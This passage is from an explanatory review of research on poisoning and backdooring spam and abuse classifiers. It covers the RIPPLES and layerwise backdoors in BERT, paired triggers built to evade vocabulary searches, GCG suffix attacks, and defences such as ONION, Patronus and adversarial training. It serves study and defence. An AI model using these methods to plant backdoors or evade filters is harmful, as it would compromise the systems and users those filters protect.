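|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | about 1% | 4%, with up to 30% poison | 7% |
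| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | about 1% | 4%, with up to 30% poison | 10% |
| Enron-Spam | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% | shown only as a graph | large gap between limit and attack |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 23%, with 3% poison | large gap between limit and attack |

Steinhardt and colleagues describe both text datasets as significantly easier to attack than the images. The gap between the certified limit and the actual attack leaves the worst case for text uncertain. Part of the gap arises because word counts must be whole numbers. The certificate is calculated without this constraint, which gives a hypothetical attacker extra freedom, while the real attack must use whole numbers and may miss the best whole-number solution.

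When the filters estimated the class averages from poisoned data, the images remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photos. The poison had shifted the averages, so the filters measured distance from the wrong points and let through examples they should have discarded.

### Poison that passes the outlier filters

The same three researchers then worked on attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that, with 3% poison, their strongest attack raised the test error on Enron-Spam from 2.9% to 23.7%. The defender used the poisoned data itself to judge which examples were suspicious, and discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The researchers tried five filters separately, and 23.7% is the error with the most effective one.

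The five defenses included versions of the sphere and slab filters. The others discard messages that the classifier fits badly, messages far from their five nearest neighbours, and messages that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker places poisoned messages close together, so that each has plenty of neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that this need not weaken the attack, because copies of just two messages, one labelled ham and one labelled spam, can do anything to this type of linear classifier that a more varied set could. The attacker can vary the copies slightly to get around a defender who deletes exact duplicates.

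To get past the filter that discards badly fitting messages, the attacker first picks harmful word weights for the classifier to learn, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters. They found candidates by adding mislabelled test messages to the clean data and training on the mixture. They then searched for poison that pushes the classifier towards these weights and fits them well, so that the poison no longer looks odd once the attack has worked. An otherwise similar attack without decoys produced a classifier error of only 10.0%.

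The calculations produce fractional word counts, which the attacker has to round. A count of 0.3 becomes 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. The average count stays the same, but the average of the squared count rises from 0.09 to 0.3. Over thousands of words, this can push a message outside the sphere. The attack allows for the extra distance in advance and repeats each rounded message two or three times to keep the poisoned messages clustered.

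| Attack | How it finds the poison | Enron-Spam error with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Adjusts the poison step by step to increase test loss | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | Solves for poison that leads training to the decoy weights | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | Repeatedly adds the worst message that still fits the decoy weights | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

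The Enron data has 4,137 training messages and 1,035 test messages. The total matches subset 1 of Enron-Spam, so the result probably concerns one employee's mailbox. Poison equal to 3% of the training set is about 124 messages. About 30% of the Enron messages are spam, so a filter that blocked nothing would have an error rate of about 30%. The poisoned filter's error rate is nearly as high, at 24%, and some of its errors may be legitimate messages that it blocked.

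This attacker knows and controls much more than the one who sent dictionaries to SpamBayes. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the clean training data and the test messages, and choose the label of each poisoned message. Someone who can only send email can expect it to be labeled spam, but would struggle to get a strange list of words labeled ham. An attacker with accounts at a large email provider might manage it by marking such messages as "not spam". The poisoned messages needn't contain readable sentences, because the classifier only counts words. A person checking the training data might notice them, but the study concerns collections too large to check by hand.

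### Why word counts leave room for poison

An ordinary email uses a tiny part of the vocabulary. Suppose each email contains 100 different rare words, once each, from a vocabulary of 5,000. Each of these words adds about 1 to the email's squared distance from the class average, and the absent words add almost nothing, so the distance is about √100 = 10 for nearly every email, even the most typical. A sphere filter that keeps 95% of clean mail must allow distances of around 10, and an attacker's email with 100 carefully chosen words lies at that distance too. The distance depends mostly on how many rare words an email contains and very little on which ones they are.

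The slab filter has a different gap. Words equally common in ham and spam don't move a message along the line between the two averages, so the attacker can use them freely. Steinhardt and colleagues blame the weakness of the film-review data on its thousands of irrelevant words, which don't move the two classes further apart but do enlarge the space of messages that pass the filters.

Koh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Enron but call it speculation. The number of features can't be the whole reason, because Dogfish also has more features than training examples, yet the influence attack raised its error only to 8%.

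Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally increased the error under the sphere filter. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the word weights small and so limits the effect of any one message. It is the usual remedy for memorising, and a classifier with more word weights than training emails might seem likely to memorise the poison. With the stronger penalty, however, the classifier could no longer fit both the poison and the clean mail, and it fitted the clean mail worse.

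### What could still protect a filter

The attacks were weaker when the attacker misjudged how the defender trained the classifier. If the defender used a different loss function, or stopped after one pass through the data, the filter that discards badly fitting messages greatly reduced the damage. The other four filters didn't help much. Keeping the training method secret may therefore give some protection, although Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers could respond by choosing poisoned messages that fit better.

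They doubt that better outlier detectors will solve the problem, which they trace to the loss function. If a classifier could minimise its number of mistakes, poison making up a fraction ε of the training data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to its error on the clean training data, or about 3 percentage points for 3% poison. The hinge loss allows much more damage because it has no upper limit, so a few messages far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Capping the loss might help, but it makes training harder and could give the attacker a new way to interfere.

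Another option is to keep a set of messages known to be clean and judge new ones against it, as RONI does. This works only while the set stays clean, and an owner who can collect enough trusted mail could train on that mail alone. In 2018, Koh and colleagues considered statistical methods that tolerate a share of corrupted data promising, but had not yet tried attacking these methods.

### Later work on poisoning text classifiers

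Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks, where the same poison may succeed in one training run and fail in the next. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* reports that BERT and GPT-2 filters are susceptible to "data poisoning", but it uses the term for training filters on one collection, such as Ling-Spam, and testing them on another, such as Enron. The experiment inserted no harmful messages into the training data, so it measures a different problem, which is how badly a filter copes with unfamiliar mail.

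*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes an attacker who only deletes or duplicates existing training messages. It tests this on a text-message filter that checks for 48 common words, aiming each attack at one word, such as "your" or "send". Among 483 spam messages, the attacks deleted seven or eight and duplicated no more than six. An outsider can duplicate a message by sending it again, but deleting one requires access to the stored data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recommends more research on deletion and notes that poison for a language model can be tied to an idea as well as a fixed word, so searching the training data for one suspicious string could miss it.

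## Backdoors in downloaded language models

A filter can contain a backdoor even if its owner checks every training message, because someone may have tampered with the model before that training began. Training a language model from scratch costs too much for most organisations, so they usually download one, such as BERT, and fine-tune it, training it further on their own labelled messages. The download is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in BERT's weights, and the backdoors still worked after fine-tuning on clean data.

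Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pretend to host a copy of a standard model, or advertise one specialised for a particular field. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uploads a backdoored model to a public site such as Hugging Face and uses deceptive web addresses to lead people to it.

### Planning for the victim's training

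The attacker looks for weights that will contain a working backdoor after the victim has changed them:

θ_P = the θ that minimises L_P(FT(θ)).

FT(θ) stands for the weights after fine-tuning. The poisoning loss, L_P, is low when the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to messages containing the trigger. The problem has two levels because fine-tuning is also a minimisation. The victim adjusts the weights to reduce L_FT, the model's loss on the victim's own messages, and the attacker controls only the starting weights.

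An exact solution would require the attacker to repeat the victim's training for every candidate θ, and the attacker does not know the victim's settings. The simplest alternative is to ignore the victim's training and minimise L_P directly by training on messages that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. Kurita and colleagues use this as their baseline and call it BadNet, after an earlier attack on image classifiers. Fine-tuning can overwrite this backdoor, and the poisoned training can also damage the model's ordinary performance.

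Their own method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), looks one step ahead. A gradient, ∇L, lists how much a loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A fine-tuning step moves the weights a small distance, η, against the gradient of L_FT, which changes the poisoning loss by about

−η × (∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

If the two gradients point in conflicting directions, their product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe therefore adds a penalty for conflict and minimises

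L_P(θ) + λ × max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients of (2, −1) for the poisoning loss and (−1, 1) for the victim's loss. The inner product of the gradients is −3, so a fine-tuning step with learning rate η = 0.01 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.03, and RIPPLe adds a penalty of 3λ. If the inner product were +3, fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor and the penalty would be zero.

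The attacker needs data to calculate L_FT. Kurita and colleagues tested one attacker who has the victim's training set, which is realistic if that set is public, and another who has only a different dataset for a similar task.

### Giving the trigger a new meaning

The triggers were five rare strings: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". A common word would set off the backdoor by accident, and the victim's training would soon change what the model had learned about it. A rare word seldom appears in the victim's data, so its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, hardly changes. Embedding surgery exploits this in three steps:

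1. Find ten words that indicate the target class, such as ham. The attacker trains a simple linear classifier and picks words with large weights, favouring common words because they are more likely to mean the same thing in the victim's data.
2. Fine-tune a clean copy of the model and average its embeddings for those words.
3. Replace the embedding of each trigger with this average, then run RIPPLe.

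Kurita and colleagues call the combination RIPPLES. For Enron-Spam, the words chosen in the first step included "vince", "louise", "2001", "thanks", "attached" and the two fragments into which BERT splits "enron". Vince and Louise are probably Vince Kaminski and Louise Kitchen, whose mailboxes supply the ham in two of the six subsets. The trigger therefore started with a meaning close to "Enron mail from 2001", which would be much less useful against another company's filter.

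### Offensive tweets

For tweets, the attacker wanted the model to label offensive posts as harmless. The victim fine-tuned BERT on the OffensEval tweets, and the researchers inserted three triggers into each offensive test tweet, which averaged about 32 words. The table gives the label flip rate and the macro-averaged F1 score on unaltered tweets, both in per cent. The last column shows the flip rate when the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate (η) and smaller batches.

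| Attacker's data | Method | Label flip rate | F1, unaltered tweets | Flip rate, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 7.3 | 80.2 | 13.9 |
| OffensEval | BadNet | 99.2 | 78.3 | 56.7 |
| OffensEval | RIPPLe | 100 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| OffensEval | RIPPLES | 100 | 79.3 | 100 |
| Jigsaw comments | BadNet | 74.2 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Jigsaw comments | RIPPLe | 80.4 | 79.4 | 65.0 |
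| Jigsaw comments | RIPPLES | 96.7 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| Founta tweets | BadNet | 79.5 | 77.3 | 49.6 |
| Founta tweets | RIPPLe | 87.1 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Founta tweets | RIPPLES | 100 | 80.9 | 91.3 |

An attacker who had only Founta and colleagues' tweets could still use RIPPLES to flip every label. The victim would have no reason to suspect anything, because the poisoned model scored 80.9 on ordinary tweets, compared with 80.2 for the unpoisoned model.

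The higher learning rate weakened most of the backdoors. In separate tests on film reviews, raising the learning rate alone reduced RIPPLES's flip rate from 100% to 65%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. This fits RIPPLe's design, since its penalty accounts for only one small step from the starting weights, and larger steps move the model further from them. Kurita and colleagues suggest defending against backdoors by fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate at which training still works. This defence would have done little for the tweets, where RIPPLES still flipped at least 81.7% of labels.

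The triggers can also be meaningful words. RIPPLES used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers and made the classifier label every negative film review as positive. Kurita and colleagues didn't test company names on spam, but an advertiser whose brand name was the trigger wouldn't need to add anything odd to its messages.

### Enron mail

The attack was much less successful on spam. The emails averaged 328 words, and the researchers inserted 30 triggers into each, about one for every 11 words, as in the tweets. Nobody tested how readers would react to an advertisement containing these stray fragments.

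| Attacker's data | Method | Label flip rate | F1, unaltered email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Enron-Spam | BadNet | 97.1 | 41.0 |
| Enron-Spam | RIPPLe | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| Enron-Spam | RIPPLES | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Ling-Spam | BadNet | 97.3 | 41.0 |
| Ling-Spam | RIPPLe | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Ling-Spam | RIPPLES | 60.5 | 68.8 |

BadNet has the highest flip rate, but its F1 score is only 41.0, so the victim would notice the attack as soon as they tested the filter. The backdoor may not have worked either. A filter that labelled every message as ham would score about 41 if 70% of the test messages were ham. If that is what happened, BadNet's filter let nearly all spam through with or without the trigger.

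Only RIPPLES with the victim's own data produced a backdoored filter that looked normal, and the backdoor flipped the classification of 57.8% of the spam. RIPPLe alone did no better than an untouched model, so embedding surgery made the difference. The penalty can't have contributed much, because Kurita and colleagues reduced its weight, λ, from the 0.1 used for the other tasks to 0.00001 after finding that the model never learned the backdoor at 0.1. They tuned λ on held-out Enron mail, which an attacker with only Ling-Spam couldn't have done. Even with this help, the Ling-Spam attacks ruined the filter's ordinary performance.

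Kurita and colleagues suggest that the label on spam was hard to flip because the trigger has to outweigh strong signals, with repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. They couldn't test a higher learning rate on Enron-Spam because training at that rate failed even on clean mail.

A spammer may not need a backdoor to beat such a filter. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* identified 11 "magic words" for Enron mail. BERT and GPT-2 filters without backdoors missed every spam email when these words were added at the start. The attacker has to discover these words, whereas the maker of a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance.

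### Searching the vocabulary for triggers

One precaution is to compare a downloaded file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest.

Kurita and colleagues propose a test of the downloaded model itself. The user inserts each word in the vocabulary into a sample of messages, measures how often it changes the predicted label, and plots that rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. A rare word that flips most labels is suspicious. On film reviews and tweets, the trigger words were easy to distinguish from other rare words. On Enron-Spam, they were harder to pick out because they flipped fewer labels.

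*WeDef* (2022) includes a version of this test that inserts each word into 100 clean texts and flags the word if more than 90% of the texts change label. The test works best against the most damaging backdoors, and this threshold would probably miss the Enron triggers, since even 30 of them together flipped only 57.8% of the spam.

### Poisoning every layer

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) set out to defeat both a high learning rate and a search of the vocabulary. BERT processes text through a stack of layers, and fine-tuning mostly changes the upper ones. Earlier attacks calculated the poisoning loss from the top layer's output, so they placed the backdoor in the layers that the victim would later change.

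Li and colleagues instead attach the same small classifier to every layer and add up the losses:

total loss = sum over all layers of (loss on triggered text with the attacker's label + loss on clean text with the correct label).

This forces even the lowest layers to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the backdoor had weakened only in the top few layers.

A trigger can also be a pair of strings, such as "cf" and "bb". An extra loss term trains the model to ignore either string on its own, so a search that tries one word at a time does not find the trigger. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so testing each in 100 messages takes 3 million classifications. Testing every pair in the same number of messages would take about 45 billion.

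The next table shows label flip rates, in per cent, for victims who fine-tuned on Enron-Spam. Each email contained only one trigger or one pair of triggers.

| Method | Attacker had Enron-Spam | Attacker had Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 33.6 | 2.0 |
| RIPPLe without embedding surgery | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| Layerwise, single trigger | 48.4 | 2.4 |
| Layerwise, paired trigger | 72.4 | 32.2 |

All the poisoned filters had F1 scores between 98.2 and 98.7 on unaltered mail, compared with 99.0 for an unpoisoned one. BadNet no longer ruined the filter, probably because Li and colleagues trained it on clean messages as well as poisoned ones. They also fine-tuned on Enron mail at the higher learning rate without the failure that Kurita and colleagues reported.

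The paired trigger did better than the single one, which surprised Li and colleagues. They suggest that the model has to learn a connection between the two strings, and that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase it. On film reviews, pairs did slightly worse than single triggers, so the advantage may be specific to spam. The comparison also leaves out RIPPLES because they considered its embedding surgery unfair, although that was the part that had worked on Enron-Spam.

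### Deleting odd words

A defender can also leave the model alone and remove triggers from incoming messages. ONION, a 2021 defence by Qi and colleagues, relies on the fact that a string like "cf" makes a sentence harder for a language model to predict. *MSDT* (2022) gives its formula for how suspicious the *i*th word is:

suspicion(i) = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without word i.

If a sentence has a perplexity of 400 with "cf" and 120 without it, the suspicion score of "cf" is 280. Before passing the text to the classifier, ONION deletes every word that scores above a chosen threshold.

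Repeating the trigger can defeat ONION. *UOR* (2023) tests a backdoor attack on Enron mail, tweets and other texts. It suggests that deleting one of several triggers in a message leaves the perplexity high, so no single word stands out as the cause. The same may happen in an email with 30 triggers. ONION also can't help when the trigger isn't a word. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) points out that some backdoors respond to a sentence's grammatical structure, which leaves no odd word to delete.

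*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes another defence, RAP. The defender designs a small change to the text that sharply lowers the classifier's confidence on clean messages. A trigger overrides the rest of the message, so if the change hardly affects the confidence score, the message probably contains a trigger.

### Triggers as spurious correlations

A backdoor resembles the shortcuts, or spurious correlations, that classifiers learn from Enron-Spam by accident. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used this resemblance to find poisoned training messages. For each word, they compare how often messages containing it have a given label with how often all messages do:

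z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the share of messages containing the word that have the label, p is the share of all messages that have it, and n is the number of messages containing the word.

Suppose 60% of tweets in a training set are labelled harmless. If "thanks" appears in 200 tweets, 75% of them harmless, its score is about 4. If a trigger appears in 2,000 tweets, all labelled harmless, its score is about 37. He and colleagues discard messages containing any word whose score is roughly 18 standard deviations or more from the average. They can apply the same calculation to grammatical structures.

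They tested the method on OLID, the dataset behind OffensEval 2019, after poisoning 20% of the training tweets. When the triggers were rare words, checking words alone found every poisoned tweet and discarded no clean ones. Their full method, which also checks grammar, discarded 15.5% of the clean tweets. After this cleaning, the model labelled 32.8% of offensive tweets with the trigger as harmless, compared with 99.9% without a defence. A model that had never seen poisoned data mislabelled almost as many of the same tweets, 32.6%. When He and colleagues cleaned the training data with ONION instead, the rate was 99.8%.

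Enron-Spam would be a harder test for this method. In the earlier example, "enron" appeared in 40% of ham and 0.1% of spam. Across the whole dataset, those rates would give it a z-score of about 83, more than twice the trigger's score above. Many other names and project words would also score highly, so the defender would have to tell a planted shortcut from dozens of accidental ones.

The method also doesn't protect against Kurita and colleagues' attack, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The method inspects the training data, and a victim who downloads a poisoned model may have clean training data.

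### Backdoors that work on any task

RIPPLES and layerwise poisoning require the attacker to know whether the victim is building a spam filter or an abuse detector, but newer attacks such as NeuBA and POR do not. Both train the model to represent any text containing a trigger as a fixed list of numbers, regardless of the rest of the text. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the classifier assigns that list one of the victim's labels. The attacker plants several triggers with different lists, so that at least one is likely to produce a useful label.

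*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks and several defences on OLID, Founta and colleagues' tweet dataset and Enron-Spam. The table gives attack success rates (%) for one of two versions of POR. The paper's results for the other version contain repeated rows.

| Defence | OLID tweets | Founta tweets | Enron-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, for comparison | 30.9 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
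| None | 100.0 | 99.7 | 35.4 |
| ONION | 75.8 | 62.5 | 9.9 |
| Pruning | 98.7 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| X-GRAAD | 100.0 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| Patronus, with fine-tuning | 31.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

ONION reduced the attack's success but also cut the model's accuracy on Founta and colleagues' tweets from 94.3% to 86.8%, probably because slang and unusual names look like triggers. Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean text. *Unmasking Backdoors* introduced X-GRAAD and tested it against RIPPLES and other attacks. X-GRAAD looks for words with an unusually strong influence inside the model and adds noise to them. It made almost no difference on OLID or Enron-Spam.

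Patronus searches for words that act like a backdoor's trigger. In a backdoored BERT, texts with the same trigger had almost identical representations, with an average similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical). The similarity between these texts and the same texts without the trigger was only 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model. The search starts with random words and repeatedly replaces them with words whose effect is closer to this pattern. The defender can then block messages containing the words it finds, or train the model on such messages with their correct labels.

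The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. Only about half of the words it flagged in backdoored models were real triggers, but retraining on the others reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhao and colleagues tested only attacks that give triggers fixed representations, so the results don't show whether the search would find a RIPPLES trigger, whose embedding resembles those of ordinary words.

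The attacks again worked less well on Enron-Spam than on OLID, and both versions of POR also worked less well on it than on Founta and colleagues' tweets. Zhao and colleagues also found that POR succeeded over 99% of the time on IMDB's long film reviews, so the length of the emails can't be the whole reason. POR succeeded about 98% of the time on Ling-Spam, so spam classifiers don't always resist it.

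Unlike Ling-Spam and IMDB, Enron-Spam combines clear signals with a large training set. Ling-Spam has fewer than 3,000 messages, so fine-tuning on it changes the model less. IMDB has about as many training texts as Enron-Spam, but opinions are harder to recognise than Enron-Spam's spam. If these differences explain the Enron results, a company that fine-tunes on a few thousand messages has less protection than those results suggest. Nobody has tested this explanation by fine-tuning the same poisoned model on Enron samples of different sizes.

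Zhao and colleagues also tried GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as BERT. NeuBA succeeded on 95.3% of Founta and colleagues' tweets, and retraining with the triggers Patronus found reduced this to 8.5%. Research on larger models now mostly uses other kinds of text. *Plato's Form* (2026), for example, tests its defence on film reviews, grammar, sentence comparison and chatbot conversations, but not on spam or abuse data.

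## Whether larger language models make more robust spam filters

BERT resisted most attacks on Enron-Spam when the attacker saw only its decisions. It has about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger language models do better at most language tasks, so a company might expect them to make filters that are harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this on models of many sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, with Enron-Spam as one of their tasks.

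### The models and tasks

The researchers used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They were all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), so they differ in little besides size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and more capable, and the ones tested have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuning the model on 20,000 examples. The replacement makes the models smaller, so the Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, of the smallest and largest models before any attack.

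| Task | What the classifier decides | Pythia, 7.6M | Pythia, 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an Enron-Spam email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
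| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | – |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 | – | – |

A seventh task measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models could be pushed into answering harmful requests.

On ordinary email, a Pythia filter with 1,500 times as many parameters as a smaller one was one percentage point more accurate. It would also need about 1,500 times as much computation per message, so a provider would need another reason to choose it, such as better resistance to attack.

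### How GCG chooses the added text

All three attacks in the study add a short string to the end of the message and leave the rest alone. They differ in what the attacker needs to see:

- RandomToken is decision-based. It adds ten random tokens and, if the label doesn't change, replaces them with ten new ones, up to 1,280 times.
- BEAST is score-based. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. A small language model proposes likely next tokens, and the attack keeps the seven strings that bring the classifier closest to the wrong label.
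- GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, is white-box. Zou and colleagues developed it in 2023 to make chatbots answer harmful requests.

GCG starts with ten arbitrary tokens. Like HotFlip, it uses the classifier's gradient, here to estimate how much each possible token replacement would change the error. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist 256 promising replacements for each position. It then tries 128 randomly chosen swaps from these shortlists, keeps the best one, and repeats the process with the new string.

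GCG ran for ten rounds on each email and tested 1,280 strings, the same number as RandomToken. It found a separate string for every email, which makes it a stronger attack than a single string meant to work on all of them.

### What size alone buys

Larger Pythia models were often harder to fool, but not on every task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against almost 100% of the smallest model's correct answers and less than 20% of the largest's. On WordLength, size made no difference. On spam, the success rate was higher against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter model.

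Gleave, one of the researchers, said in a talk on an earlier version of the study, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), that the attacks' success rate on spam fell from about 90% to 10% as the models grew about a thousandfold. He called this improvement very inefficient and the overall pattern across tasks "a mess". The team's first workshop paper, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), had reported "little to no benefit" from size without a defence.

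In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed more robust on film reviews and on the Harmless task, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's training data reduced the differences between sizes, because it was very large and larger models had written much of it. The range of sizes was also narrower, with the largest model 28 times the size of the smallest.

Later results suggest that even the improvement on film reviews may be specific to Pythia. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) also used ten rounds of GCG with ten added tokens. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against film-review classifiers built on both Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Pythia (1.4 billion parameters).

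### Counting the attacker's costs

An attacker who uses more compute, or calculations, can try more strings. But one round of GCG takes far more compute against a large model than a small one, so comparing raw totals would make large models look robust just because they take more compute to run. Howe and colleagues therefore divide the compute used in an attack by the compute used in the target's pre-training, the general training that comes before fine-tuning.

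Training a model takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about 2. If a Pythia model has N parameters and an attack runs it over T tokens,

share of pre-training compute ≈ (2 × N × T) / (6 × N × 300 billion) = T / 900 billion.

The model's size cancels out, so equal shares of pre-training compute allow equal amounts of searching against models trained on the same amount of text. A millionth of pre-training compute covers about 900,000 tokens, enough to run the model over a 300-token email 3,000 times. The formula leaves out the compute needed to calculate gradients. The same share allows much more searching against Qwen2.5, which was trained on far more text. Its exact training totals aren't public, so the researchers had to estimate them.

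Measured this way, attacks improved steadily as the attacker spent more. The results roughly fit

log₁₀(success rate / failure rate) = *a* × log₁₀(compute) + *b*,

where a smaller slope, *a*, means that extra spending helps the attacker less. With an invented slope of 0.5, spending 100 times as much would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%, or one of 50% to about 91%.

Attacks usually gained less from extra compute when the target model was larger. On spam, this was true for GCG but not for BEAST, which gained more against larger models in both families. The effect of model size on a spam filter's robustness can therefore depend on the attack.

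### Training on the added strings

Adversarial training improved the filters' robustness much more than increasing model size did. In each round, the researchers ran GCG on 200 training messages and added the attacked versions to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 messages, taking up to 80% from the pool and favouring those that were recently added or that the classifier got most wrong. They also made GCG search for longer in later rounds, because a weak attack soon stops finding strings that fool the classifier.

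On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of retraining, when the researchers had generated only 1,000 attacked messages. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary messages. The researchers measured these rates by running new attacks on the retrained models.

An attack that used 0.0001% of pre-training compute succeeded about 50% of the time against spam filters built on Pythia language models. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pre-training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

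Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that small models used less in total. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

### Attacks the training left out

Models trained against GCG also became more robust to BEAST and to a version of GCG that searched for twice as long. These gains were similar for large and small models.

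Training on a weaker attack, RandomToken, helped less against GCG. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit just from learning that messages can end in strange text, while large models need harder examples.

The position of the string mattered most. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the large Pythia spam filters kept most of the robustness they had gained from adversarial training. The smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the string at the start, adversarial training didn't reliably protect models of any size, though the researchers ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

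A spammer can put the string first, although readers would then see it before the advertisement. The obvious remedy is to train with strings in many positions. Howe and colleagues didn't test this, and it would make training take more computation, because the model has to reprocess everything that comes after a string near the start.

### Who gains as both sides spend more

The researchers also calculated how much compute an attacker needs per message to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changes as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute increased the amount the attacker needed, but did not double it. If quadrupling the defender's compute only doubled the attacker's, for example, the defender would need a hundred times as much compute to make the attacker use ten times as much.

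In a 2024 talk, Gleave was more optimistic, describing the attacker's and defender's compute as growing in proportion, though the defender already needed orders of magnitude more. In the 2025 version, the attacker's compute grows less than proportionally to the defender's, and more slowly still when the attacker uses a method or position that the defender didn't train on.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless see a possible long-run advantage for defenders. As models got larger, attacks required more compute relative to adversarial training. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. None of the models tested had reached that point, and the data support the trend only up to about 12 billion parameters. Part of the trend is probably due to larger models needing more compute to run, since the attacker has to run the model for every string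 tested.

A larger spam filter also needs more compute for every email it checks, but the comparison counts only the compute used for adversarial training. A filter that needs little compute to defend may still not be worth using if it needs too much to run.

The comparison also sets the resources needed to attack one message against those needed to protect against all of them. This is unfair to the defender if every spam message needs its own string, but spammers send the same advertisement to millions of people, and a string that works once will keep working on identical copies until the provider updates the filter.

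### Cheaper adversarial training

The defender uses most of their compute to search for strings. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by changing the numbers that represent the message inside the model. It shifts them in the direction that most increases the error, then trains the model to give the correct label anyway.

He and colleagues tried to reduce the computation further. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small correction to its internal representation of the end of the message. They worked out the harmful changes using a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in some components removed. The table gives attack success rates on 100 Enron-Spam messages for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

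| Training | GCG | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 96% | 55% |
| Howe and colleagues' method, four rounds | 11% | 3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 29% | 11% |
| He and colleagues' method | 8% | 2% |

All four filters were at least 99% accurate on ordinary messages. In tests on film reviews, each training step took about an eighth as much compute with He and colleagues' method as with Howe and colleagues' method.

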